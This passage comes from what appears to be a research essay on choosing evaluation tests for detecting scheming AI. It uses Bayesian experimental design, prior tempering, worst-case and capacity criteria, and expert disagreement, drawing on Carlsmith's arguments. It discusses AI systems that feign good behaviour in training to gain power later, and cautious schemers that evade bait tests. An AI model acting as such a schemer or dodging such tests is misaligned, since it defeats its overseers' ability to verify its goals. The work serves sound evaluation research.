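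A rule from dose-finding trials avoids that decision. The *functional uniform* prior in *Accounting for parameter uncertainty in two-stage designs for Phase II dose-response studies* (2014) spreads probability evenly over the distinguishable shapes of the response curve, however many parameter values produce each one. By this rule, goals that predict the same behaviour on every available test count as one, and so do the three schemer sub-goals. The count then depends on the available tests, so a new test that separated two kinds of schemer would raise the schemers' share of the prior probability.

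Sloman and colleagues give a reason not to treat either kind of flat prior as safe. Their simulated memory experiments used two flat priors, one even over the parameters and the other spread as widely as possible over the predictions. When the experimenter assumed one and the simulated people were drawn from the other, the mismatch pushed belief towards the wrong model.

### One prior to choose tests, another to draw conclusions

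A tester can use a flattened prior to pick tests, then apply Bayes' rule to the results with the prior they actually hold. Statisticians call the first the *design prior* and the second the *analysis prior*. Consonni and Deldossi trace the practice back at least to Tsutakawa's 1972 work on bioassay.

Using one prior to plan an experiment and another to analyse it usually has almost the opposite purpose to the AI tester's. Chaloner and Verdinelli, in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, favour criteria that use all available knowledge for planning and a noninformative prior for analysis. Pan and Banerjee (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Approach for Sample Size Determination*, show the problems that can arise from using a single prior to decide how large a trial must be to show that a treatment works. A very vague prior makes huge harms and huge benefits equally likely, so the forecast chance of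 success stays at 50% however many patients enrol. A very precise prior determines the conclusion before any patient enrols. A precise design prior combined with a vague analysis prior avoids both problems and, in the limit, reproduces the standard power calculation.

The AI tester wants a flatter prior for choosing tests and a sharper one for drawing conclusions. When the tester chose tests using their own prior, an AI could pass the 95% stopping rule after two good results on test A, without being run on test B. If the tester uses the tempered prior to choose tests, they run test B after a good result on test A. If the AI behaves well there too, updating the tester's own prior gives the intended goal a probability of 95.5%, and testing stops, still after two runs.

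| The AI really is | Labelled "intended", own prior chooses tests | Labelled "intended", tempered prior chooses tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 99% | 99% |
| Reward-seeker | 1% | 11% |
| Schemer | 99% | 11% |

The rule now clears 11% of schemers instead of nearly all of them, but it also clears 11% of reward-seekers, because one good result on test A no longer leads to a second run. Averaged over the tester's own prior, the total share of wrong labels rises from 3.2% to 4.2%. A tester who counts all mistakes equally should therefore use their own prior to choose tests. If overlooking a schemer is more than about 1.6 times as bad as any other mistake, the tempered prior does better.

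### Is it incoherent to use two priors?

In the standard theory, which Chaloner and Verdinelli credit to Lindley, a person has one set of beliefs and so uses the same prior to forecast the results and to interpret them. *Bayesian, classical and hybrid methods of inference* (2018) calls a two-step method incoherent because its prior changes between the steps. Both steps draw conclusions from data, so the final probabilities don't correspond to anyone's beliefs.

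A flattened or tempered prior used only to choose tests, by contrast, does not bias the analysis. Bayes' rule uses the tester's own prior, the results and the likelihoods, and the probability that a schemer takes the bait on test B is 0.9 whatever led the tester to run it. The tester's final probabilities are therefore those that their own prior warrants, given the results. A badly chosen design prior can still waste runs.

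The charge has more force against the choice itself, because the tester is passing up a test that they themselves expect to be more informative. One defence is that the planner and the reader of the results may be different people. De Santis and Gubbiotti (2016), in *A decision-theoretic approach to sample size determination under several priors*, consider a trial with an enthusiastic planner, a moderately hopeful company and a sceptical regulator, each with a separate prior. The company must act on the regulator's estimate, so the planner looks for the smallest trial in which the company expects to lose little by doing so.

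*A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (Tarek, 2026) gives a formula for a teacher choosing an experiment for a student whose prior the teacher knows. The teacher uses their own prior to predict the results, and scores each experiment by the average KL divergence of the student's posterior from the student's prior. If the teacher and student have the same prior, the score is the ordinary EIG.

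This formula gives a strange result in the running example. If the student holds the 0.70/0.28/0.02 prior and the teacher knows for certain that the AI is a schemer, test A scores 0.33 bits and test B scores 0.25. The teacher therefore chooses test A, which cannot distinguish a schemer from an obedient AI. Test A occasionally convinces the student that the AI is a reward-seeker, and the formula counts that large mistaken shift in the test's favour. Sloman and colleagues, who study the same quantity, warn that it measures how far beliefs move, not whether they move in the right direction.

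The teacher can fix this by scoring each test only on how much it raises the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the truth. Test B then scores 2.35 bits and test A scores 0.20. If the teacher holds the tempered prior instead of being certain, test B scores 0.22 and test A scores 0.50, close to their scores under the tempered prior alone.

The repaired score also suggests a better answer to the charge of incoherence. For each hypothesis, it multiplies the design probability by what the test would teach if that hypothesis were true, then adds up the results. A design probability can always be written as the tester's real probability times a weight. For the tempered prior, the weights are 0.79 for the intended goal, 1.25 for the reward-seeker and 4.7 for the schemer. The tester therefore makes the same choices as a coherent person who believes the original prior and cares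 about six times as much about learning the truth when the AI is a schemer as when it has the intended goal. *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) allows for something similar, since its design prior may represent an effect the researcher expects or one they think is worth detecting.

Sloman and colleagues warn that a vague prior can be a poor guide to informative tests, which matters most when better knowledge is available. Chaloner and Verdinelli describe a laboratory that had run 54 similar experiments on the potency of one drug, and suggest using those results as the prior for the next. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems whose real goals are known, so a tester who tempers a 2% estimate is discarding opinion more than measurement.

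### Improbable, or only underweighted?

If flattening the prior is a way of caring more about some hypotheses, the tester might do better to state directly how much each one matters. On this view, the 2% may be accurate, and test B scores badly because EIG leaves out the harm a missed schemer could do.

The remedy comes from the general formula that Chaloner and Verdinelli use. For each possible result of a test, the tester finds the decision with the lowest expected loss, then averages those losses over the results. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* compares this approach to betting on an improbable outcome because the payoff is large and the possible loss small. Ferry (2023), in *Experimental Design for Operational Utility*, scores equipment tests by the operational impact of what testers learn from them, since rough knowledge of something important can be worth more than precise knowledge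 of something trivial.

Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, except that overlooking a schemer has a loss of c. The tester keeps the 0.70/0.28/0.02 prior. The value of a run is how much it lowers the expected loss.

| Cost of overlooking a schemer (c) | Value of one run of test A | Value of one run of test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
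| 400 | 0 | 0 |

Test B becomes better than test A when c exceeds 14, the ratio of the reward-seeker's probability to the schemer's. Below 14, the reward-seeker's higher probability outweighs the greater harm from a schemer.

The last row shows a weakness of scoring single runs this way. When c is 400, the tester treats every AI as a schemer, and one good result on test B would not change that. Two would, so test B is still worth running, but the tester has to evaluate two runs together to see this.

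A tester could reach the same decisions by raising the schemer's prior. Multiplying 0.02 by 14 and rescaling gives a prior of 0.56/0.22/0.22. With that prior and equal costs, the tester would choose the same tests and apply the same labels as with the original prior and c = 14, but would report different probabilities. If the AI takes the bait once on test B, the original prior puts the chance of a schemer at 16% and the raised prior puts it at 72%. A developer who read the second figure would think the evidence far stronger than the tester does. Keeping beliefs and costs separate also lets the tester update one without the other. For example, a new safeguard that limits what a schemer could do should lower c without changing the probability that the AI is a schemer.

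With costs included, the better test still depends on the prior. For a colleague who puts schemers at 0.2%, test B is better than test A only when c exceeds 140. People may also disagree about c as sharply as they do about probabilities. Farrow and Goldstein, in *Trade-Off Sensitive Experimental Design*, let the experimenter state such trade-offs imprecisely and look for the designs that remain in contention. If the tester can say only that c lies between 10 and 30, both tests remain in contention, but if c lies between 20 and 100, test B is better throughout.

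Flattening the prior suits a tester who distrusts it, while weighting errors by the harm they would do suits a tester who fears the damage a schemer could cause. If a reliable survey of similar AIs showed that exactly 2% were schemers, the first tester would be satisfied and flattening the prior would be a mistake, but the second would be as worried as before. Flattening also raises the weight of every improbable hypothesis, including harmless ones. If the hypothesis that the AI secretly favours long answers also had a prior of 2%, it would get the same boost as the schemer hypothesis.

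A tester with both worries can temper the prior at τ = 0.5 and then weight each mistake by how bad it is. Test B is then the better choice if overlooking a schemer is more than about 3.7 times as bad as any other mistake.

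## Worst-case priors

A tester who flattens or tempers a prior still ends up with a single prior, which may also be wrong. A more cautious tester could consider many priors, find each test's lowest expected information gain (EIG) under any of them, and choose the test whose lowest EIG is highest. This is useless if the tester considers every possible prior, because one of them gives the intended goal a probability of 1. Every test has an EIG of zero under that prior, so all tests tie.

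The tester therefore has to limit the set of priors. Statisticians call the limited set an *ambiguity set*.

### A neighbourhood around the tester's own prior

Go and Isaac include every prior q that lies within a fixed KL divergence of the tester's prior p:

D(q‖p) ≤ ε

The radius ε is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). Their two blood tests illustrate the criterion. Both have an EIG of 0.31 bits for a patient with a 50% chance of being ill. If the chance could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the sensitive test's EIG could fall to 0.28 bits but the balanced test's only to 0.30, so a cautious doctor would choose the balanced test.

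The lowest EIG in the set is hard to find when there are many hypotheses. EIG is concave in the prior, so its low points lie at the edges of the set, and a search can get stuck at the wrong one. Go and Isaac avoid this with an approximation. The EIG under q averages each hypothesis's divergence from the mixture of predictions under q. They keep the mixture M from the original prior instead:

approximate EIG = Σ q_i × D(P_i‖M)

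This is linear in q, and it overstates the true EIG by the divergence between the two mixtures, which is never more than ε. The lowest value over the set then has a formula with one unknown, λ, however many hypotheses there are:

lowest score = max over λ of [−λε − λ ln Σ p_i × exp(−D_i/λ)]

Here D_i means D(P_i‖M), in nats. The lowest-scoring prior is proportional to p_i × exp(−D_i/λ), so the hypotheses that the test reveals best lose the most probability. For test A and a radius of 0.02 nats, λ is about 1.2, and the reward-seeker's probability falls from 28% to 19%. The approximate lowest score is 0.37 bits, and the exact one is 0.35 bits.

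In larger problems the tester must estimate these divergences by simulation. The algorithm draws hypotheses at random from the prior, estimates D_i for each, and puts the estimates into the formula instead of averaging them. The result is close to the ordinary average when the radius is small and approaches the smallest estimate as the radius grows. The formula also helps when simulations use too few samples, because they often overestimate some of the divergences and the formula gives those less weight.

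Go and Isaac tried the method on three standard problems. In a study of consumer preferences, they compared the original prior with another 0.2 nats away. The robust score was below the EIG under both priors, and it favoured a different experiment than ordinary EIG did. In a problem about dividing participants between two groups, an estimator that tends to overestimate was badly wrong for some designs with 30 inner samples and needed at least 100 to stabilise. A radius of 0.001 hardly changed its estimates, while 0.1 improved the bad ones and left the others unchanged. But in the preference problem, a radius of 0.1 pushed the estimates below the true EIG. Go and Isaac doubt that anyone can usually know the right radius in advance, and suggest matching it to the size of the simulation error.

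### A neglected hypothesis gets less attention

The tester with the 0.70/0.28/0.02 prior might hope that this kind of caution would make up for too low an estimate of schemers. The table gives each test's exact lowest EIG at several radii.

| Radius (nats) | Lowest prior for reward-seeker | Lowest EIG of test A (bits) | Lowest prior for schemer | Lowest EIG of test B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
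| 0 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.020 | 0.049 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even at a radius of 0.001, test B loses more than a quarter of its score, while test A loses 4%. At 0.02, test B's score falls to zero.

Removing a hypothesis with prior probability p_i and rescaling the rest gives a prior whose KL divergence from the original is −ln(1 − p_i) nats. This is 0.02 nats for the schemer and 0.33 for the reward-seeker, so a hypothesis with a low prior can be removed within a small radius. Raising the schemer's prior to 30% would take 0.58 nats. As the radius grows, the set therefore includes priors that rule out the schemer long before it includes priors that make the schemer likely. Including priors that make the schemer likely would not help test B, because it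 scores higher under them and the criterion counts only the lowest score.

Guarding against small errors in the prior therefore makes the tester neglect the low-prior hypothesis even more. If the tester gave that hypothesis 2% but should have given it 30%, the method guards against 2% being too high when it was actually too low.

A fixed radius can also end testing early. Suppose the radius is 0.05 nats and the tester centres the set on their current beliefs after each run. After one good result on test A, the probability of the intended goal is 93%. A prior that rules out the reward-seeker is now 0.04 nats from the tester's beliefs, and one that rules out the schemer is 0.03 nats away. Both priors are inside the set, so both tests score zero.

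Go and Isaac designed the criterion for priors that are roughly right. Their three problems concern continuous quantities, where losing any single value hardly matters. The criterion works less well for a short list of hypotheses when one of them is improbable but important.

To avoid the problem, a set of priors must not let any hypothesis's probability shrink towards zero. One option is to include every prior that mixes 80% of the tester's own prior with 20% of any prior. The schemer hypothesis then has a probability of at least 1.6%, and the lowest scores are 0.039 bits for test B and 0.39 bits for test A. This prevents further neglect of the schemer hypothesis, but test B still scores about a tenth as much as test A.

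To give test B a real chance, the tester has to set a minimum probability for each hypothesis. If every prior in the set gives each hypothesis at least 10%, the lowest score is 0.21 bits for both tests. This is easy to calculate because the score is a concave function of the prior, so it is lowest at one of the set's three corners. But the result depends on the minimum the tester chooses, and choosing 10% is much the same judgement as flattening the prior and has to be defended in the same way.

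### The prior that maximises EIG

Go and Isaac also define an optimistic version, which scores each test by its highest EIG in the set. At a radius of 0.02 nats, the optimistic score is 0.50 bits for test A and 0.12 for test B, so the gap between them narrows.

With no limit on the radius, the optimistic score becomes a test's highest EIG under any prior. Information theorists call this the *capacity* of a channel, which is the most information that one signal can carry on average. Here the hypothesis is the message and the test result is the signal. *Capacity of Random Channels with Large Alphabets* (Sutter, Sutter and Lygeros, 2015) uses capacity as an upper bound on the EIG of an experiment.

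Capacity usually has no simple formula, but the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm approximates it. Each step multiplies every hypothesis's probability by 2^D_i, where D_i is its divergence in bits, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This adds probability to the hypotheses that the test reveals best, which is the opposite of what Go and Isaac's worst case does. For test B, one step raises the schemer's probability from 2% to 9%, and further steps take it to 50%.

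The prior that achieves capacity also has a cautious interpretation. Suppose someone must write a compressed code for the results without knowing which hypothesis is true. If the code is designed for the distribution Q and the truth is P_i, it uses D(P_i‖Q) extra bits on average. The redundancy-capacity theorem, which Yagli, Altuğ and Verdú (2017), in *Minimax Rényi Redundancy*, extend to more risk-averse measures of cost, says that the smallest worst-case loss equals the capacity:

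min over Q of max over i of D(P_i‖Q) = max over p of Σ p_i × D(P_i‖M)

The best Q is the mixture of predictions under the capacity-achieving prior. This mixture is equally far from every hypothesis to which that prior assigns positive probability, so no hypothesis can cause an unusually large loss.

Yagli and colleagues work through an example in which one input always produces the same signal and the other produces it half the time. The channel's capacity is log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits. A test that schemers fail half the time and non-schemers never fail has the same structure, and its capacity-achieving prior assigns a 40% probability to the AI being a schemer.

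For one run each of tests A and B, the capacity-achieving prior is about 26% intended, 37% reward-seeker and 37% schemer. The reward-seeker and the schemer get more weight because they differ from each other on both tests, while the intended AI differs from each of them on only one. Because the prior depends only on what the hypotheses predict, splitting "schemer" into three sub-goals with the same predictions would leave their combined share at 37%, whereas a uniform prior would increase it.

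The capacity-achieving prior can also give a hypothesis zero probability. This happens if the tester adds the hypothesis that the AI is erratic and misbehaves half the time on both tests, because that hypothesis's predictions are too close to the mixture of the other hypotheses' predictions. A tester who started from that prior could never conclude that the AI is erratic, whatever the results.

Scoring tests by capacity has a related fault. The original tests A and B tie at 0.53 bits, but if schemers are cautious and take the bait only 20% of the time, test B's capacity is about 0.014 bits, so the tester would choose test A every time. Ordinary EIG gives low scores to tests for hypotheses that the tester thinks improbable, while capacity gives low scores to tests for hypotheses that are hard to detect, which would include careful scheming however probable the tester thought it was.

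### An adversary who also distorts the likelihoods

Go and Isaac assume that the likelihoods are right. Abdulsamad and colleagues drop that assumption and model the problem as a game. The tester chooses a test, or a random mixture of tests, and an adversary then chooses the real joint distribution of hypotheses and results, q(i, y), within a KL budget around the tester's model. The adversary can make the prior, the likelihoods, or both wrong. With an unlimited budget, it would make the results independent of the hypotheses, and every test would be uninformative.

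The tester's payoff is how much the result improves the logarithm of the probability they give to the true hypothesis, compared with stating their original prior:

payoff = D(q(i, y)‖p_i × q(y))

Here is the derivation in outline for one test:

1. Turn the budget into a price. The adversary minimises the payoff plus β times D(q‖p), the distance from the tester's model.
2. Replace q(y), the adversary's distribution of results, with an arbitrary forecast ν(y), and minimise over ν as well. This changes nothing, because the closest forecast is q(y) itself.
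3. For a fixed ν, the adversary's best choice is a geometric blend of the tester's model and a world where results carry no information: q(i, y) ∝ [p_i × P_i(y)]^α × [p_i × ν(y)]^(1−α), where α = β/(1 + β).
4. Minimise over ν.

What remains is a quantity called Sibson's mutual information:

I_α = α/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ_y [Σ_i p_i × P_i(y)^α]^(1/α)

As α approaches 1, the adversary loses all power and the formula gives ordinary EIG. As α approaches 0, every test's score goes to zero.

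The blend in the third step also determines how the tester should interpret the results. The prior p_i appears in both brackets, and its exponents α and 1 − α add up to 1. The likelihood appears only in the first. The adversary's posterior is therefore

q(i | y) ∝ p_i × P_i(y)^α

This is Bayes' rule with a tempered likelihood. Each result counts for less while the prior keeps its full weight, even though the adversary could have distorted either the prior or the results.

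For test B at α = 0.5, the inner sum for misbehaviour is 0.98 × √0.1 + 0.02 × √0.9 = 0.329, and its square is 0.108. For good behaviour, the square is 0.876. The squares add up to 0.984, and −log₂ 0.984 is 0.023 bits.

| Criterion | Test A (bits) | Test B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EIG | 0.440 | 0.049 |
| Sibson, α = 0.9 | 0.408 | 0.043 |
| Sibson, α = 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.023 |
| Sibson, α = 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.005 |

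Test B falls from a ninth of test A's score to about a twelfth. Abdulsamad and colleagues show that for α near 1, the criterion subtracts a penalty for how much the information gained varies across outcomes. The tester usually learns almost nothing from test B and occasionally learns a lot, so its penalty is proportionally larger.

Unlike the score for the neighbourhood of priors, this score never drops to zero. The payoff compares the tester's final beliefs with their original prior, so if the adversary removes the schemer, the tester gains by learning that the original prior was wrong. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) proves that Sibson's measure never scores one test above another if the tester could imitate the first test's results by randomly altering the second's, so the weakened test B can't outscore the original.

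Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments on each of two problems. In a linear regression, the experimenter assumed normal noise but the real noise had heavier tails. In an A/B test, which compares success rates in two groups, the real counts varied more than the experimenter assumed. Ordinary Bayesian updating produced intervals that contained the true value much less often than they were supposed to, and tempering corrected much of this shortfall.

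Tempering improved estimates more in the A/B test than in the regression. With the best design at each α, the typical error in the regression fell only from 0.257 at α = 1 to 0.247 at α = 0.056. In the A/B test it fell from 0.106 to 0.071 at α = 0.115, then rose again at smaller α. Part of the gain in the A/B test came from the tempered updating rather than the choice of design, because tempering also cut the error for randomly chosen designs, from 0.109 to 0.090 at best.

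A version of the A/B test with 100 participants is more worrying for a tester concerned about neglect. At α = 1, the best design put 41 people in the first group. At α = 0.147 and below, it put nobody there, so the experimenter learned nothing about that group. The error was still lower than at α = 1, except at the smallest value tried, 0.011. But the simulation drew the true success rates from the experimenter's own prior, so relying on that prior for the unmeasured group added little error. The same design would be much riskier if the prior were wrong.

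### How a tempered likelihood slows learning

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) derives a similar update differently. It replaces the likelihood with a loss function that measures how badly each hypothesis fits a result, and a learning rate ω sets how much each result counts. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is the tempered likelihood again, with ω in place of α. The paper's score, the *Gibbs expected information gain*, is the average KL divergence of the new beliefs from the prior, where each possible result is weighted by how well it fits under the same loss.

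Abdulsamad and colleagues call such methods ad hoc because the weights don't come from a worst-case argument. Barlas and colleagues seek a different kind of coherence, in which the same loss is used both to choose the experiment and to interpret its results. The two scores can lead to different designs. In the 100-person A/B test, the design chosen using the Gibbs score at a learning rate of 0.147 put 39 people in the first group, while the one chosen using Sibson's score put none. The Gibbs design had a slightly higher typical error, 0.076 against 0.071. In the running example the difference is unimportant, since at ω = 0.5 the Gibbs score is 0.154 bits for test A and 0.015 for test B, again a ratio of about ten to one.

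The effect on later runs matters more. At α = 0.5, a good result on test A divides the odds on the reward-seeker by 3 instead of 9, so an adaptive tester takes longer to switch to test B.

| Tester's prior for schemer | Good results needed, α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.2% | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| One in a million | 6 | 12 | 29 |

Tempering the likelihood makes the original prior's influence last about 1/α times as long, while tempering the prior shortens it. A tempered likelihood doesn't help the tester who stops at 95% confidence. At α = 0.5, they stop after three good results on test A instead of two, and they still never run test B on any AI.

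Barlas and colleagues found the same drawback in one of their four test problems. They gave a regression a deliberately poor prior and ten experiments to recover from it, and chose a learning rate of 1 because lower rates could slow learning and worsen the results. In a drug-concentration problem with five measurements, where half the readings could be outliers, they chose 0.2. The robust method then did well with outliers if its loss function discounted readings far from the expected value. It did worse than ordinary Bayesian design when the model was right. When the model was wrong, plain tempering at 0.2 did worse as more data came in, and they suspect that the rate was too low for it.

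Low learning rates therefore suit a tester who trusts the prior more than the likelihoods. For AI goals, both are doubtful.

### Tests that mislead

Tempering reduces the damage from wrong likelihoods. In the earlier example, the tester lists only bold schemers and sees a cautious one take the bait twice in ten runs of test B. Ordinary updating put the odds of intended against schemer at about 19 million to 1, and tempering with α = 0.5 lowers them to about 26,000 to 1. The odds still favor the wrong hypothesis, because tempering shrinks the evidence from each result without changing its direction.

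*On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that when the models are wrong, the designs ranked most informative can do harm by producing confident errors. *Blackwell monotonicity*, a rule of experimental design, also fails. Under this rule, an experiment is worth at least as much as any other whose results it can be used to imitate. Ten runs of test B should therefore be worth at least as much as one, since the tester can ignore nine. But against a cautious schemer, one run lowers the logarithm of the probability assigned to scheming by 1.9 bits on average, and ten runs lower it by about 19.

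Even when the likelihoods are right, more information can also do harm if someone acts on the results by a fixed rule. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) proves that extra information is always safe for such a rule only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the beliefs it is given. Suppose a developer labels an AI a schemer whenever the probability exceeds 15%. Without test B, the tester's 2% prior leads to the label "intended", which is wrong 30% of the time. One case of misbehaviour on test B raises the schemer's probability to 16% and changes the label, although the AI is still more likely to have the intended goal. Running test B therefore increases the developer's error rate from 30% to 35%.

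Callahan and Catanach defend the *expected generalised information gain*, a score that Catanach and Das (2023) proposed in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*. It is the average change in the log-probability of the truth when the results come from the true process but the tester updates beliefs with their own model. Unlike EIG, it can be negative. If all schemers are cautious, test B scores −0.037 bits for the tester with the 2% prior, who expected 0.049.

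The tester doesn't know the true process, so Catanach and Das suggest either specifying a set of plausible models or checking how the score changes when the assumed model changes slightly. A tester who followed the first suggestion would have to think of the cautious schemer, and would then do better to add it to the list of hypotheses than to drop test B for its negative score, because dropping the test would leave schemers untested again.

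Catanach and Das also offer a criterion that favours experiments able to reveal that the model is wrong. In a hundred runs of test B, an intended AI would misbehave about 10 times, give or take 3, and a bold schemer about 90 times. A cautious schemer would misbehave about 20 times, which would give the tester good reason to doubt both of the other hypotheses.

It is less clear how much moderate errors matter when the budget is small. *ProbeAudit* (2026) simulated a problem much like the AI tester's, with five candidate mechanisms, ten possible probes, a budget of four, and 1,250 tasks per condition. When the forecasts were wrong, EIG did slightly better than a rival selection rule for some kinds of error and slightly worse for others, but the differences were too small to be statistically clear.

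## Choosing tests when experts' priors disagree

A tester who guards against a wrong prior usually starts from their own prior, as Go and Isaac do when they consider every prior within a small KL divergence of it. Most priors in such a set don't represent anyone's beliefs. If several experts have stated their priors, the tester can guard against those instead, but must then find one set of tests for people who disagree.

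### How far apart the experts are

Carlsmith estimated in 2023 that a specific kind of hypothetical model would have about a 25% chance of doing well in training in substantial part to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The model is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He thought that shorter training tasks could lower the risk and that more powerful models would pose a higher risk.

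Other estimates rest on different assumptions. One safety researcher who would have guessed about 25% in 2022 now estimates about 15%, but the 15% is for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, and it allows for whatever precautions their developers take. Carlsmith's figure assumes ordinary training. Two such numbers may differ partly because the experts are estimating different things, so a tester who wants to combine their priors should first ask them all about the same system.

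Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. The answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. About a tenth of those contacted replied, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

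Estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ even more. Field reports that the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, also an AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave probabilities between 5% and 95% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Half of their answers lay between 14% and 50%.

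None of these figures can serve as a prior over goals, because the chance of a catastrophe also depends on safeguards, politics and dangers unrelated to AI goals. Someone who sees AI as a tool might even reject all three goal hypotheses in the running example, since under each of them the AI is trying to bring something about.

### The arguments behind the priors

Most of the case for expecting schemers is a counting argument. A reward-seeker must value one particular thing, reward on the episode. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and any of these would give it a reason to do well in training. There are therefore far more possible schemers than reward-seekers that would earn high reward, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

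Carlsmith does not accept this strict version, because training may favour one class of model over another. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is only weak evidence about where Bob ate, since he may prefer Mexican food. Someone who doesn't know his taste might reasonably spread their probability over cuisines instead of restaurants. A tester using a flat prior faces the same choice when deciding how finely to divide the schemers.

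His own view rests on a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason training would avoid it. He admits that this is not especially principled. Critics reply that a count is no evidence until someone explains how likely training is to produce each kind of network.

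Strong selection can also outweigh a large difference in the number of possible goals. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but engineers can still build one. Carlsmith points out that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, a hundred training updates that each halved the remaining possibilities would offset the difference. This applies only if training selects against schemers, which he thinks it might, because schemers have to do extra reasoning.

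Carlsmith roughly estimates how much extra computation a schemer needs to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. If that reasoning takes ten steps and the model has at most 10,000 steps for each input, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. A schemer might save some of the network's capacity by having a simpler goal, but Carlsmith estimates that a concept such as honesty takes up at most 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning uses a larger share of the model's resources than the simpler goal saves.

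This toy calculation compares two resources and assumes a model that answers in a single pass. A reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, may have thousands of spare steps, and a short stretch of scheming would use few of them.

Another consideration favours reward-seekers over schemers. Carlsmith imagines a man who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps altering his brain to make him stack better. He might become obsessed with bricks. A schemer that pursues reward throughout training could likewise lose its original goal and come to want reward for its own sake.

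According to a newer argument, language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict human text, and reinforcement learning adds comparatively little, mostly about how to solve particular kinds of problem. If so, a model's step-by-step reasoning should stay close to human patterns, which seldom include doing well on a maths problem in order to protect a secret long-term goal.

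This argument will weaken if developers use much more reinforcement learning on longer tasks, or train models to reason in ways that don't resemble human text. It rests partly on the lack of scheming in the written reasoning of 2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1 during ordinary training. But those models may not have had any long-term goal to scheme for, and if so, their reasoning is weak evidence about later models that do.

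Two experts could know all these arguments and weigh them differently. Suppose Ana is impressed by the cost of scheming and the brick-stacking story, while Ben finds the counting argument more persuasive. Their priors are:

| | Intended | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Ana has the same prior as the tester in the running example, so test A, the honest test, scores 0.44 bits for her and test B scores 0.05. Ben's scores are the reverse.

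### When experts disagree about the tests

Ana and Ben agree about how each kind of AI would behave on each test, but experts may disagree about that too, in which case their likelihoods differ. Suppose two other experts share the prior 0.70/0.15/0.15. One thinks a schemer would take the bait on test B 90% of the time, and the other thinks 20%, because a careful schemer would suspect a trap. The first expert scores test B at 0.29 bits, about 37 times the second's score of 0.008. Ana's and Ben's scores for test B differ only ninefold, even though Ben thinks schemers are 14 times as probable as Ana does.

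More testing can increase the disagreement between these two experts. If the AI behaves well on three runs of test B, the first expert's probability that it is a schemer falls from 15% to 0.02%, while the second's falls only to 11%. When experts agree on the likelihoods, as Ana and Ben do, each result multiplies their odds by the same factor, and enough evidence will lead them to nearly the same conclusion.

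Listing bold and cautious schemers as separate hypotheses turns the disagreement about likelihoods into one about priors. It also avoids the error of averaging the two predictions and assuming that a schemer takes the bait 55% of the time. The average works for one run but not for several. An AI that takes the bait 55% of the time would pass three runs in a row about 9% of the time. If the AI is equally likely to be a bold schemer or a cautious one, the chance is about 26%, because a cautious schemer often passes.

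*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies an extreme case, in which someone receives signals that could be anything from useless to perfect. The person minimises *regret*, the gap between their belief and the belief they would hold if they knew how good the signals were. If they prepared for the worst case instead, they would assume that the signals were useless and ignore them. Under the regret rule, someone who starts at 50% and receives one signal should move to 75%, halfway between the right belief for a useless signal and the right belief for a perfect one. If the source is informative, this person eventually learns the truth from many signals, but much more slowly than someone who knows how good the signals are.

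Disagreement about priors can also stop affecting which test to run first if one test is weak. If Ana and Ben both believed that schemers take the bait only 20% of the time, Ben would score test B at 0.01 bits and test A at 0.05. He would then agree with Ana that test A should run first, although it cannot reveal the schemers he is worried about.

### Averaging the priors

The simplest way to combine Ana's and Ben's priors is to average them, which gives 0.70/0.15/0.15. Under this prior, tests A and B both score 0.29 bits, more than the average of the two experts' own scores, 0.24 bits for either test.

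EIG is concave in the prior, so a blend of priors never scores less than the same blend of scores. The gap is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the experts' own predictions, which gives

EIG under the averaged prior = average of the experts' EIGs + average of D(M_k‖M̄)

Here M_k is expert k's prediction for the test and M̄ is the average prediction. On test A, Ana expects misbehaviour with probability 0.324 and Ben with probability 0.116, so the average is 0.22. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.76 bits and the average entropy of their predictions is 0.71 bits, so the difference is 0.05 bits.

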